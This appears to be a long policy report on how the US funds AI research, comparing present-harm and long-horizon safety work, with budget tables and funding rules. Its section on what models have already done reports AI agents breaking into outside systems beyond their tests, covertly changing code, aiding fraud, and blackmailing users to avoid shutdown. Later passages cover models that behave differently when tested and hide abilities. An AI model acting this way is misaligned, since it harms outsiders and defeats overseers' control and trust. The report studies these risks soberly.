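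Critics replied that NSF was abandoning a legal duty, because Congress requires it to broaden participation in science. That argument is strong for programmes that recruit more women into engineering, but it matters less for AI research, which has a simpler defence. An auditor has to compare groups to find out whether an algorithm treats them equally. Obermeyer's team found the bias in the hospital algorithm this way, and their correction did not give anyone extra points for race. Someone who believes firmly in equal treatment therefore has good reason to fund such audits.

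The second reason is free speech. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said the agency would not support work on misinformation "that could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans. This concern deserves to be taken seriously, because a tool that automatically labels false claims can also label unpopular ones, and a government that pays for such tools may be tempted to use them. But it does not seem to justify cancelling work on election security or on protecting machines from hackers.

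The agencies' concession in the California case weakens this reason further. NSF said it wanted to protect people from having their views suppressed, then conceded that it had picked grants to cut because of the views they expressed or seemed to express. In NSF's defence, every administration changes what the agency supports, and choosing to fund one subject over another is not censorship. If the Supreme Court takes the case, it may have to decide how far the government's freedom to choose subjects extends to grants an agency has already made.

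The third reason is competitiveness, which the administration has applied to AI more directly than the other two. The administration wants American companies to lead the world, and in August NSF presented its new calls as a way to secure "American technological leadership". An official who accepts that goal might well prefer to fund new materials or better algorithms rather than another study of what is wrong with existing products.

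The plaintiffs in the SBE lawsuit answered with examples of social science that proved useful, including methods for matching kidney donors with patients and the ideas behind Google's search engine. Because the plaintiffs chose these examples, they do not show what an average grant achieves. A better argument comes from the research by Demirer and colleagues, in which programmers wrote far more code with AI but released only a little more software. A government that wants AI to make its companies more productive needs to know where such bottlenecks are, and engineers will not find them by testing only the model.

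None of the three reasons explains why NSF should close SBE altogether, since most of SBE's work on economics, language or child development favours no group and restricts no one's speech. The plaintiffs say the administration considered these fields "woke", though that is not an official description. Their lawyers say NSF has not publicly explained the decision. The closest it has come is the spokesperson's remark that the agency was preparing to carry out the president's agenda.

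## Whether long-horizon work takes money and attention from present harms

For years before the administration cut research on discrimination and misinformation, critics had complained that long-horizon research takes money and attention from work on present harms. That claim is also the third premise of the priority argument. The administration, however, never said it was making the cuts to pay for work on catastrophic risk.

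In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender accused AI companies of publishing reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, objected in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023) that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". According to AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), stories about existential risk have "narrowed the scope for policy intervention". Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that treating speculative disasters as calculable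 "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today".

The critics make one or more of three claims. Long-horizon work might cause the public to lose interest in present harms, legislators and regulators to neglect them, or funders to stop paying for research on them. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### How headlines about catastrophe affect public concern

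The claim about the public is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

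Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed each rating.

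| | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability of causing existential harm** | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | n/a | +0.25 |
| **AI's capability of causing immediate harm** | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | n/a | +0.12 |
| **Likelihood of immediate harm** | 1 to 10 | n/a | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| **Impact of immediate harm** | 1 to 10 | n/a | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously. Five of the six results on immediate harm are positive, but only the 0.18 in the first study is clearly more than chance.

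Only the −0.42 result points towards distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by luck. After a correction for this, the −0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold, with a p-value of 0.051. In the third study the same effect was +0.11 with a p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4. A fall as large as the one in the second study therefore seems unlikely. But the second study differed from the third in that half its participants were British and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them.

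So the experiments are fairly good evidence that reading about long-term risks does not distract individuals from present harms. They cannot settle what legislators or funders do, because participants could rate both dangers as serious, while a Senate committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation that makes one grant has less money for the next. Lobbyists and donors also spend years trying to influence officials, while the participants read five headlines. In comments to the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, likewise concludes that the study leaves open the effect on funding and regulatory attention.

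Warnings about extinction may also hold too little public attention to take much away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote that campaigns based on existential risk had not produced lasting public engagement, but that concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships or mental health.

### What legislators and regulators did

Alarm about extinction from AI grew quickly in the spring of 2023. In March an open letter called for a pause in training the most capable models, and in May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year an AI governance researcher whose work was closer to the catastrophic-risk side checked whether present harms had lost attention or money since. He looked at new policies, Google searches, prominent critics'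 Twitter follower counts, and foundation grants.

The policies gave little sign that present harms were being neglected. President Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. The exception was the British summit on AI safety in November, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international processes and national governments were better placed than the summit to deal with bias and misinformation.

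Counting bills tends to overstate attention, because a member of Congress can easily introduce one and most never become law. The order is better evidence because agencies had to act on it.

The researcher analyzed the searches with a statistical model that accounted for rising interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The estimates depend on nothing else driving both kinds of search, which is unlikely because a product launch or a lawsuit can prompt searches for several of these subjects in the same week. The researcher also estimated that interest in existential risk slightly reduced interest in Paul Christiano, even though he works on existential risk. The researcher called this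 evidence weak.

All the before-and-after comparisons also have the problem that interest in everything to do with AI was growing after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Critics of AI could have gained followers in 2023 and still gained fewer than they would have without the talk of extinction.

NIST's later actions are better evidence for the premise. Its AI Safety Institute concentrated on advanced AI in 2024, so regulators' attention did shift within that unit, though NIST also started ARIA that year.

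Loi and colleagues instead give evidence about access to lawmakers. In 2022, a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich. The following year, Heinrich was one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. This shows how a donor concerned with catastrophe can gain a hearing in Congress. To show that this took attention from present harms, one would also need to know what advice Katz gave and what the senators would otherwise have discussed.

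In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts: one by a group that warns of extinction, one by an investor who wants AI to advance faster, and one by an institute that studies present harms. They concluded that such stories can narrow the range of policies a government considers. The comparison helps explain how this might happen, but three texts are not evidence that any legislature abandoned a bill.

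AI Now also argues that warnings of all-powerful AI make today's products look more capable than they are, which speeds up their adoption and strengthens the companies that sell them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this kind of argument into steps and questions the causal links between them. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment in AI and the alarm about extinction. Even if the alarm increased investment, that alone would not show that the extra investment made people neglect present harms.

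### How much each kind of work receives

No published accounts settle whether long-horizon work takes money from work on present harms. NSF reports what it spends on AI, but not what it spends on sociotechnical research. The closest published figure is for AI spending by SBE, its social science directorate. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's 2026 budget request, puts that spending at $12.42 million in fiscal 2024, about 2 per cent of the agency's $635.65 million for AI.

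Congress directed at least $55 million of NIST's fiscal 2026 funding to AI, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks appropriations. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more, gives the same two sums.

Private donors fund both long-horizon work and work on present harms. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for AI safety research, a running total from a 2023 tally. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a coalition with $500 million to spend over five years on AI that serves people and communities.

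| | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NSF, all AI** | $636 million; $965 million | Fiscal 2024; fiscal 2025 plan | Research, education and computing |
| **SBE's part of NSF's AI spending** | $12.4 million | Fiscal 2024 | AI in the social, behavioural and economic sciences |
| **TRAILS** | About $4 million a year | 2023 to 2028 | Mainly AI and society |
| **Fairness in AI** | Up to $6.7 million a year | Three years from 2019 | Computational work on fairness; up to half from Amazon |
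| **ReDDDoT** | Over $18 million in all | From the 2024 call | AI, biotechnology and disaster prevention |
| **Safe Learning-Enabled Systems** | About $10 million a year | Two years from 2023 | Technical safety; at least $5 million in all from Open Philanthropy |
| **NIST, all AI** | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | Research and measurement |
| **CAISI** | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Part of NIST's $55 million |
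| **Open Philanthropy, AI safety** | $336 million in all | Up to 2023 | Mainly long-horizon research |
| **Ten philanthropies** | Over $200 million | Announced 2023, no timetable | Work on present harms |
| **Humanity AI** | $500 million over five years | Announced 2025 | AI and society |

The rows can't be added up to give a total for either side, because some are yearly budgets, some are pledges, and one is a sum of past grants. The first row includes several of the rows below it, and some of the same foundations took part in both private announcements, so those amounts may overlap too. Foundations fund campaigns and community groups as well as research.

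Several rows are hard to assign to one side. SBE's figure may include economists who use AI to analyse survey data but don't study its effects on people. It also leaves out some studies of people funded by the computer science directorate, which has $342 million. CAISI tests whether models can help with cyberattacks, which are both a present danger and a possible route to catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's successor paid for the experiment on covert persuasion by a chatbot already in use.

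NSF's own total is also uncertain. Its web page lists yearly AI spending of over $700 million, while its budget request for 2027 gives $965 million for 2025, more than 50% higher than in 2024. NSF warns that its AI funding may overlap with other topics and programmes, so part of the increase may come from a change in what it counted.

Even so, the table suggests that the third premise is wrong about what sociotechnical research mainly competes with for money, at least at NSF. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems cost about as much each year as SBE spent on AI, and the two together made up less than 4 per cent of NSF's AI spending in 2024. Most of the rest went to neither side of this dispute. Sociotechnical researchers who want a larger share could gain far more from the money for robotics, algorithms and computing than from the money for long-horizon risk.

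### Where the money would otherwise have gone

Whether long-horizon work takes money from work on present harms depends on what its funders would otherwise have paid for. Suppose a foundation that fears human extinction gives $1 million to a laboratory that tries to detect deception in AI models. If the laboratory did not exist, the foundation would probably fund another project on catastrophic risk, perhaps in biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy also funded, and would be unlikely to pay for an audit of hiring software. The grant therefore takes little or no money from such audits, even though $1 million could have paid for several.

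Loi and colleagues give the best reason to worry about such donors. They argue that people who multiply a small chance of extinction by a huge number of future lives will always rank it above present harms, so cooperation between the two fields breaks down. This ranking would matter a great deal if they controlled a budget that also paid for present-harm research, but when they spend their own money, it mostly affects which catastrophe they try to prevent.

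Grants from other foundations also suggest that private money for present harms was not declining. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the alarm about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so Ford may have been planning these before the spring of 2023. The two larger announcements came later, so earlier planning is a less likely explanation for them. Foundations might still have promised more if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

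Private donors can still displace present-harm research indirectly, because generous fellowships for work on catastrophic risk may attract some new graduate students who would otherwise have studied discrimination. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

A federal budget line is more likely to be a shared pool. NSF's part of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was up to $15 million over two years, or $7.5 million a year. The effect on sociotechnical research depends on where that money came from, and the possibilities are far apart:

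- **From all of NSF's AI work in proportion.** If sociotechnical research made up 5 per cent of the total (a guess, since nobody publishes the share), it would have lost $375,000 a year, about the cost of two of TRAILS's first seed grants.
- **From a specific rival.** If NSF's staff had one slot for a new programme and chose safety over fairness, sociotechnical research would have lost the whole $7.5 million a year.
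- **From outside AI.** It would have lost nothing.

NSF probably did not replace sociotechnical research with safety research, although the dates make that possibility worth considering. It issued its last call for Fairness in AI in 2021 and its first for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023. But the Fairness in AI agreement with Amazon covered only three years, and in January 2024, less than a year after the safety call, NSF launched ReDDDoT, a larger programme that admitted a much wider range of sociotechnical work.

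The premise is more plausible at NIST, because the pool of money is small and the same managers divide it. For 2025, NIST planned to spend about 80 per cent of its $50 million AI request on the AI Safety Institute. If Congress had provided only half the money and NIST had funded the institute first, little or nothing would have been left for ARIA.

By 2026 the proportions looked very different. CAISI's share of NIST's AI money was at most 18 per cent. The two budgets may not count the same activities, though, and much of the other $45 million may have nothing to do with how people use AI. Congress also raised NIST's total budget by several hundred million dollars, to $1.85 billion, so there was less reason for the two kinds of work to compete for money. ARI, an AI policy lobbying group, had led a coalition of advocacy organisations, universities and AI companies that asked for more NIST funding.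 Both sides of the dispute stood to gain from such a campaign, so they may do better by asking Congress for more money than by arguing over the existing budget.

### Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

If long-horizon research takes money from research on present harms, it should have gained when the government cut studies of discrimination and misinformation. The clearest evidence that it did not is NSF's concession in the University of California case that the agency did not move the money to other grant programmes.

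The administration did protect AI as a field. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the request for fiscal 2026, which would have cut NSF by more than half, kept funding for AI and quantum research at current levels. NSF planned to divide the AI money differently, though:

| Directorate or area | Fiscal 2024 | Request for fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
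| **Computer science** | $342.2 million | $284.5 million | −$57.6 million |
| **Biology** | $20.0 million | $50.0 million | +$30.0 million |
| **Geosciences programmes** | $2.0 million | $24.0 million | +$22.1 million |
| **Mathematics and physical sciences** | $73.1 million | $90.1 million | +$17.0 million |
| **SBE** | $12.4 million | $15.0 million | +$2.6 million |

Most of the increase would have gone to other sciences, where researchers often use AI as a tool. Computer science, the directorate that ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, would have lost the most. SBE would have received slightly more for AI, a year before the administration asked Congress to give the directorate nothing. Congress did not adopt the request as a whole, so these figures are what the administration requested, not what NSF spent.

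The request for 2027 contains a better sign that long-horizon subjects have gained ground. NSF's list of AI research for 2026 included "explainability and robustness". For 2027 this became "interpretability, control and robustness", the same three subjects as in the White House's AI Action Plan, and researchers on loss of control would probably welcome the change. "Human-AI interaction" also became "human-AI teaming", which some sociotechnical researchers might regret because it sounds more like making people and machines work well together than like finding out whom the machines harm.

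But being included in a long list doesn't guarantee funding. NSF asked for $655 million for AI in 2027, the same as it requested for 2026 and about a third less than it planned to spend in 2025. It said new investments in its AI institutes would go to AI for science and to combining AI with quantum technology. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the NSF programme closest to the concerns of long-horizon researchers, no longer accepts new proposals, and neither do Fairness in AI and ReDDDoT. CAISI's allocation in 2026 was up to $10 million, the same as the AI Safety Institute's two years earlier.

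## Whether long-horizon risk is speculative, and which research public money should buy

Even if long-horizon research takes little money from work on present harms, the government still has to decide how much of each to fund. Two premises of the priority argument support favoring work on present harms: the second, that catastrophic risk is speculative, and the fourth, that a public dollar achieves more on present harms.

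People who call the risk speculative may mean any of four things:

- **Never observed.** No AI system has caused a catastrophe or permanently escaped human control.
- **Not measurable.** Researchers cannot tell how large the risk is or whether their work reduces it.
- **Dependent on a long chain of assumptions.** A catastrophe would happen only if several doubtful claims were all true.
- **Far off in time.** Systems that could cause one are decades away.

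A danger can be speculative in one sense and not in another. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, but astronomers can estimate how often a large one hits Earth.

### The sceptical case

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers at Canadian universities and Google, also used asteroids as an example in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay responding to the 2023 statement on extinction. An asteroid strike could end humanity, but governments spend little on preventing one because it is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. The researchers thought extinction by a superintelligent AI should be an equally low priority.

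Their main reason was that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive unless machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres. Reaching that point would take a long time, with several "checkpoints" at which people could see the danger and step in.

They compared the opposing view to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad will rank it above every other danger, however improbable it is. They supported some research on the risk but opposed making it a global priority.

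El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, sorted AI risks into observable and speculative levels. He classed job losses, bias and the concentration of power as observable, and misaligned superintelligence and self-improving AI as speculative because he found no recorded case of either. He placed misaligned superintelligence at least five to ten years away and rated its tractability, meaning how much anyone can do about it, as near zero.

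His table is less one-sided than his conclusion. He also gave the concentration of power a low rating for tractability, and his figure of 300 million jobs "at risk" is a forecast, not a count of jobs lost. He cited shrinking yearly gains on a common benchmark as a sign of diminishing returns, but scores on a test capped at 100 per cent have to level off eventually.

The most careful sceptic of the three is the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examined an argument that Joe Carlsmith set out in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, all of which would have to hold by 2070:

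1. People become able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Agents that share human aims are much harder to build than agents that do not but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the second kind seek power over people.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost all power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The third and fourth steps rest on the idea that almost any agent will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad objected that this treats three claims as one: that power would be useful to many agents, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the third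 claim, which is the strongest.

One defence of that claim starts from faults in training. Developers once rewarded an agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepted that such faults happen but saw no reason to expect them to become catastrophic, because language models understand instructions much better than that agent did. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

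Another defence is a mathematical proof by Turner and colleagues, published in 2021, that an agent does better by keeping its options open under most of the ways it might value outcomes. Shutting down closes those options. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or choose one of three other outcomes. If four different values are assigned to the four outcomes at random, shutdown gets the highest value a quarter of the time.

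Thorstad replied that avoiding shutdown is a long way from overthrowing humanity. He also showed that the same counting method can favour harmless behaviour. If designers replace the single shutdown outcome with ten harmless ones, such as different ways of counting sheep, one of those ten has the highest value in 10 cases out of 13, so "most" agents would count sheep. Neither count reliably predicts behaviour, because training does not assign values at random.

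Thorstad showed that the leading arguments do not establish that AI agents would seize power, which leaves open whether they would. He wanted the case for this risk to be as strong as the policy interest it has attracted.

### What models have already done

Events in 2026 weakened the claim that nobody has observed anything of the kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

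A fifth case is harder to blame on a wrong setting, because the testers deliberately left internet access on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe worse incidents at OpenAI, where they say agents escaped and hacked other companies. Two of the three wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they tend towards the most alarming interpretation.

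Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the company's incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is a problem for Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because a model that gives the right answer about harming people when asked in conversation can still harm them while it works.

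Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported that AI agents in simulations covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. In earlier experiments in the same series, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Researchers designed these situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the results do not show how common it is.

None of this is close to a takeover. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. In Anthropic's account, the models did harm while trying to finish an assigned task, which is the sort of fault Thorstad accepted. The models in the hacking tests also ran without the public versions' safeguards. The catastrophe itself has still never been observed, but AI models have now been observed exceeding their instructions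 and affecting outsiders.

### What evaluators can and cannot measure

Anthropic has tried to estimate the risk from its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers.

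METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, reviewed that rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing.

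Limited capabilities are reassuring only until a more capable model arrives, and evaluators may not recognise one in time. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Richards and colleagues relied on people recognising such checkpoints, but it took almost four months for outsiders to learn that this one might have been crossed.

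Evaluators find a model's aims harder to measure than its abilities. Paul Christiano, whose appointment to the AI Safety Institute caused a dispute in 2024, said in a lecture that models can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its own limitations, along with the possibility that models are hiding stronger abilities than the company believes they have. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and thought it was hard to tell whether training had made models safer or had only taught them to do well on safety benchmarks.

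The complaint about measurement is partly right. Researchers can measure what a model can do and count how often it misbehaves in a test, but they have no accepted way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from those results. Research on present harms has a milder version of the same problem. NIST's ARIA pilot gave chatbots risk scores without finding out whether those with high scores did more harm.

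Outside review also catches ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. That evidence included an internal survey with too small a sample, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Forecasts and the chain of assumptions

The complaint that long-horizon risk depends on a long chain of assumptions has held up better than the other three. The incidents of 2026 give some support to Carlsmith's third and fourth steps, but provide little evidence about the fifth, in which humanity loses all power.

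A long chain need not make the conclusion unlikely, though. Carlsmith made each step conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the six steps is 80 per cent likely, the conclusion is 26 per cent likely. If each is 50 per cent likely, that falls to 1.6 per cent. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore differ by a factor of about 17 on the conclusion, and no experiment so far can narrow that gap much.

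The claim about timing has changed the most. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the American military. He put the chance in that period at "something like a coin flip" if AI development goes as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). At the same event Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said superintelligence was closer than people had expected (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

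A week later Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. That would be costly for OpenAI, so his warning does not look like marketing.

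These forecasts come from well-informed people and depend heavily on judgement. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that in an earlier interview Hinton gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, then said such numbers were "all just gut feelings". Christiano pointed to some public evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Those results show how fast capabilities are growing, but not what future systems will try to do.

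Christiano and METR do not contradict each other, because METR assessed models that existed in July, while Christiano was predicting what later ones might do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a document first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. An official could accept METR's findings and either accept or reject Christiano's forecast.

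If Christiano is right about the timing, slow public grants become less useful. TRAILS began work nearly 20 months after NSF's call, so a new institute on the same timetable would start after more than half of Christiano's three years had passed. Short forecasts are therefore a reason to fund CAISI, which already has staff, over a new university programme.

### Two rules for choosing what to fund

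One way to test the fourth premise is to estimate each grant's expected value:

expected lives saved = *p* × *N* × *r*

where *p* is the probability that the harm happens, *N* is the number of people it would kill, and *r* is the share of that harm, or of its probability, that the grant removes.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Without audits, a set of hospital algorithms is certain to cause 1,000 deaths over ten years. A $1 million grant pays for audits, and hospitals act on them and prevent 5 per cent of the deaths, saving 50 lives. Another $1 million grant pays for research on detecting deception in AI models, to help prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people in the same ten years. The table shows the expected number of lives the second grant saves.

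| Probability of catastrophe | Grant removes 1 part in 1,000,000 | 1 part in 100,000 | 1 part in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| **1%** | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| **10%** | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The audits are the better choice in six of the nine cases. The share of the risk that a grant would remove (the columns) matters as much as the probability of catastrophe (the rows), though most of the public argument is about the probability. Someone who puts that probability at 10 per cent should still prefer the audits if the research on deception would remove only a millionth of the risk, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent should prefer the research if it would remove a ten-thousandth.

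There is hardly any evidence for choosing among the columns. El Louadi rates tractability as "near-zero", which amounts to choosing the first column or something smaller. Christiano is more hopeful, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The incidents of 2026 led to some changes. For instance, the UK institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in its hacking tests, but nobody knows what fraction of the catastrophic risk such a step removes.

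The 5 per cent figure for the audits is also uncertain, because the audits in the example would save people only if hospitals acted on what the auditors found.

The example counts only people who might die within ten years. Also counting every future generation could make the second grant the better choice in all nine cases, but a funder can avoid this by counting only people now alive.

A more cautious funder might refuse to multiply guesses and instead fund only questions that a test can answer before the grant ends. Other researchers could then check the answers, and Congress could see what it paid for. The House Science Committee asked NIST for something close to this in 2023.

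This rule does not favour one side as clearly as its supporters might expect. Under it, public money would fund the hospital audit and the experiment on covert persuasion. It would also fund tests of how often a model exceeds its instructions, or whether it behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it. Both questions matter a great deal to people who worry about loss of control. The rule would probably exclude a study of how hiring software deepens inequality over several decades. It would also exclude Thorstad's paper, although that paper helps people decide how worried to be.

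The two rules also suit different stages of funding. Expected value is more useful for dividing money among subjects, because a test cannot show how much a subject matters, while testability is more useful for choosing among proposals on one subject. NSF did roughly this in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, where it chose the subject first and then asked every team for a test.

### What companies will pay for

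Another argument for the fourth premise does not depend on the odds of a catastrophe. AI companies already pay for research on how their models behave, because a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. They have less reason to pay for studies of the harm their products do to other people. If so, public money achieves more when it funds research that companies will not pay for.

The hospital algorithm fits this argument because the patients it passed over were not the manufacturer's customers, and outside researchers found the bias. Anthropic, by contrast, did not need a public grant to search its 481 million transcripts. But companies have also contributed to sociotechnical research. Researchers at Google DeepMind devised the three levels of sociotechnical evaluation, and Microsoft supplied the data for the study of software developers.

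The same reasoning applies to catastrophes, because most of the people harmed would not be the company's customers either. Owain Evans, who studies how models become misaligned, told BetaKit (*The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*) that companies put a lot of resources into making AI more powerful and "a lot less" into safety. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan welcomed industry money for safety and for research on social impacts, but warned that it was "liable to change with market conditions". They wanted much more public funding for groups outside the industry.

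Companies therefore probably underinvest in both, especially in studies of harm to outsiders. CITP's *Why Should the National R&D Strategy Prioritize Diffusion Over Innovation?*, a summary of advice that Princeton researchers gave NSF, supports funding both kinds of work. It recommends studies of how AI changes jobs, as well as long-horizon basic research that companies are less likely to do.

Public funding can also make research more independent of AI companies. METR's reviewers had to accept Anthropic's right to veto what they wrote, and the Fairness in AI researchers took money from Amazon. A government can fund researchers who have no obligations to the companies, though it still has to get them access to the models and data.

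### Whether the two kinds of research can be separated

Both funding rules treat each grant as one kind of research or the other. Researchers recently mapped the literature in two studies to measure how separate the two kinds are. The studies use the labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which only roughly match sociotechnical and long-horizon research. For example, a purely mathematical paper on fairness counts as ethics, and much safety research is about ordinary reliability.

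*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences and kept those that a keyword search and a language model assigned to AI safety or AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) combined the papers of two ethics conferences with a similar number by safety researchers, some of them unpublished drafts.

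| | December 2025 map | March 2026 map |
|---|---|---|
| **Papers** | 6,442 | 3,555 |
| **What counts as overlap** | Keywords from both fields | Discussing the other field and joining its concerns to one's own |
| **Papers that overlap** | 609 (9.5%) | 59 (1.7%) |

The first map also covered collaborations, about 83 per cent of which stayed within one field. Only 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two fields. But 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had published in both, so many researchers cross over in their own work more often than they collaborate with people from the other field.

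On the second map, 95.4 per cent of papers count as "disengaged". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper could receive the label just for not mentioning the other field, as most papers on heart disease don't mention cancer. It is hard to say whether 95 per cent is unusual without a comparison to other neighbouring fields.

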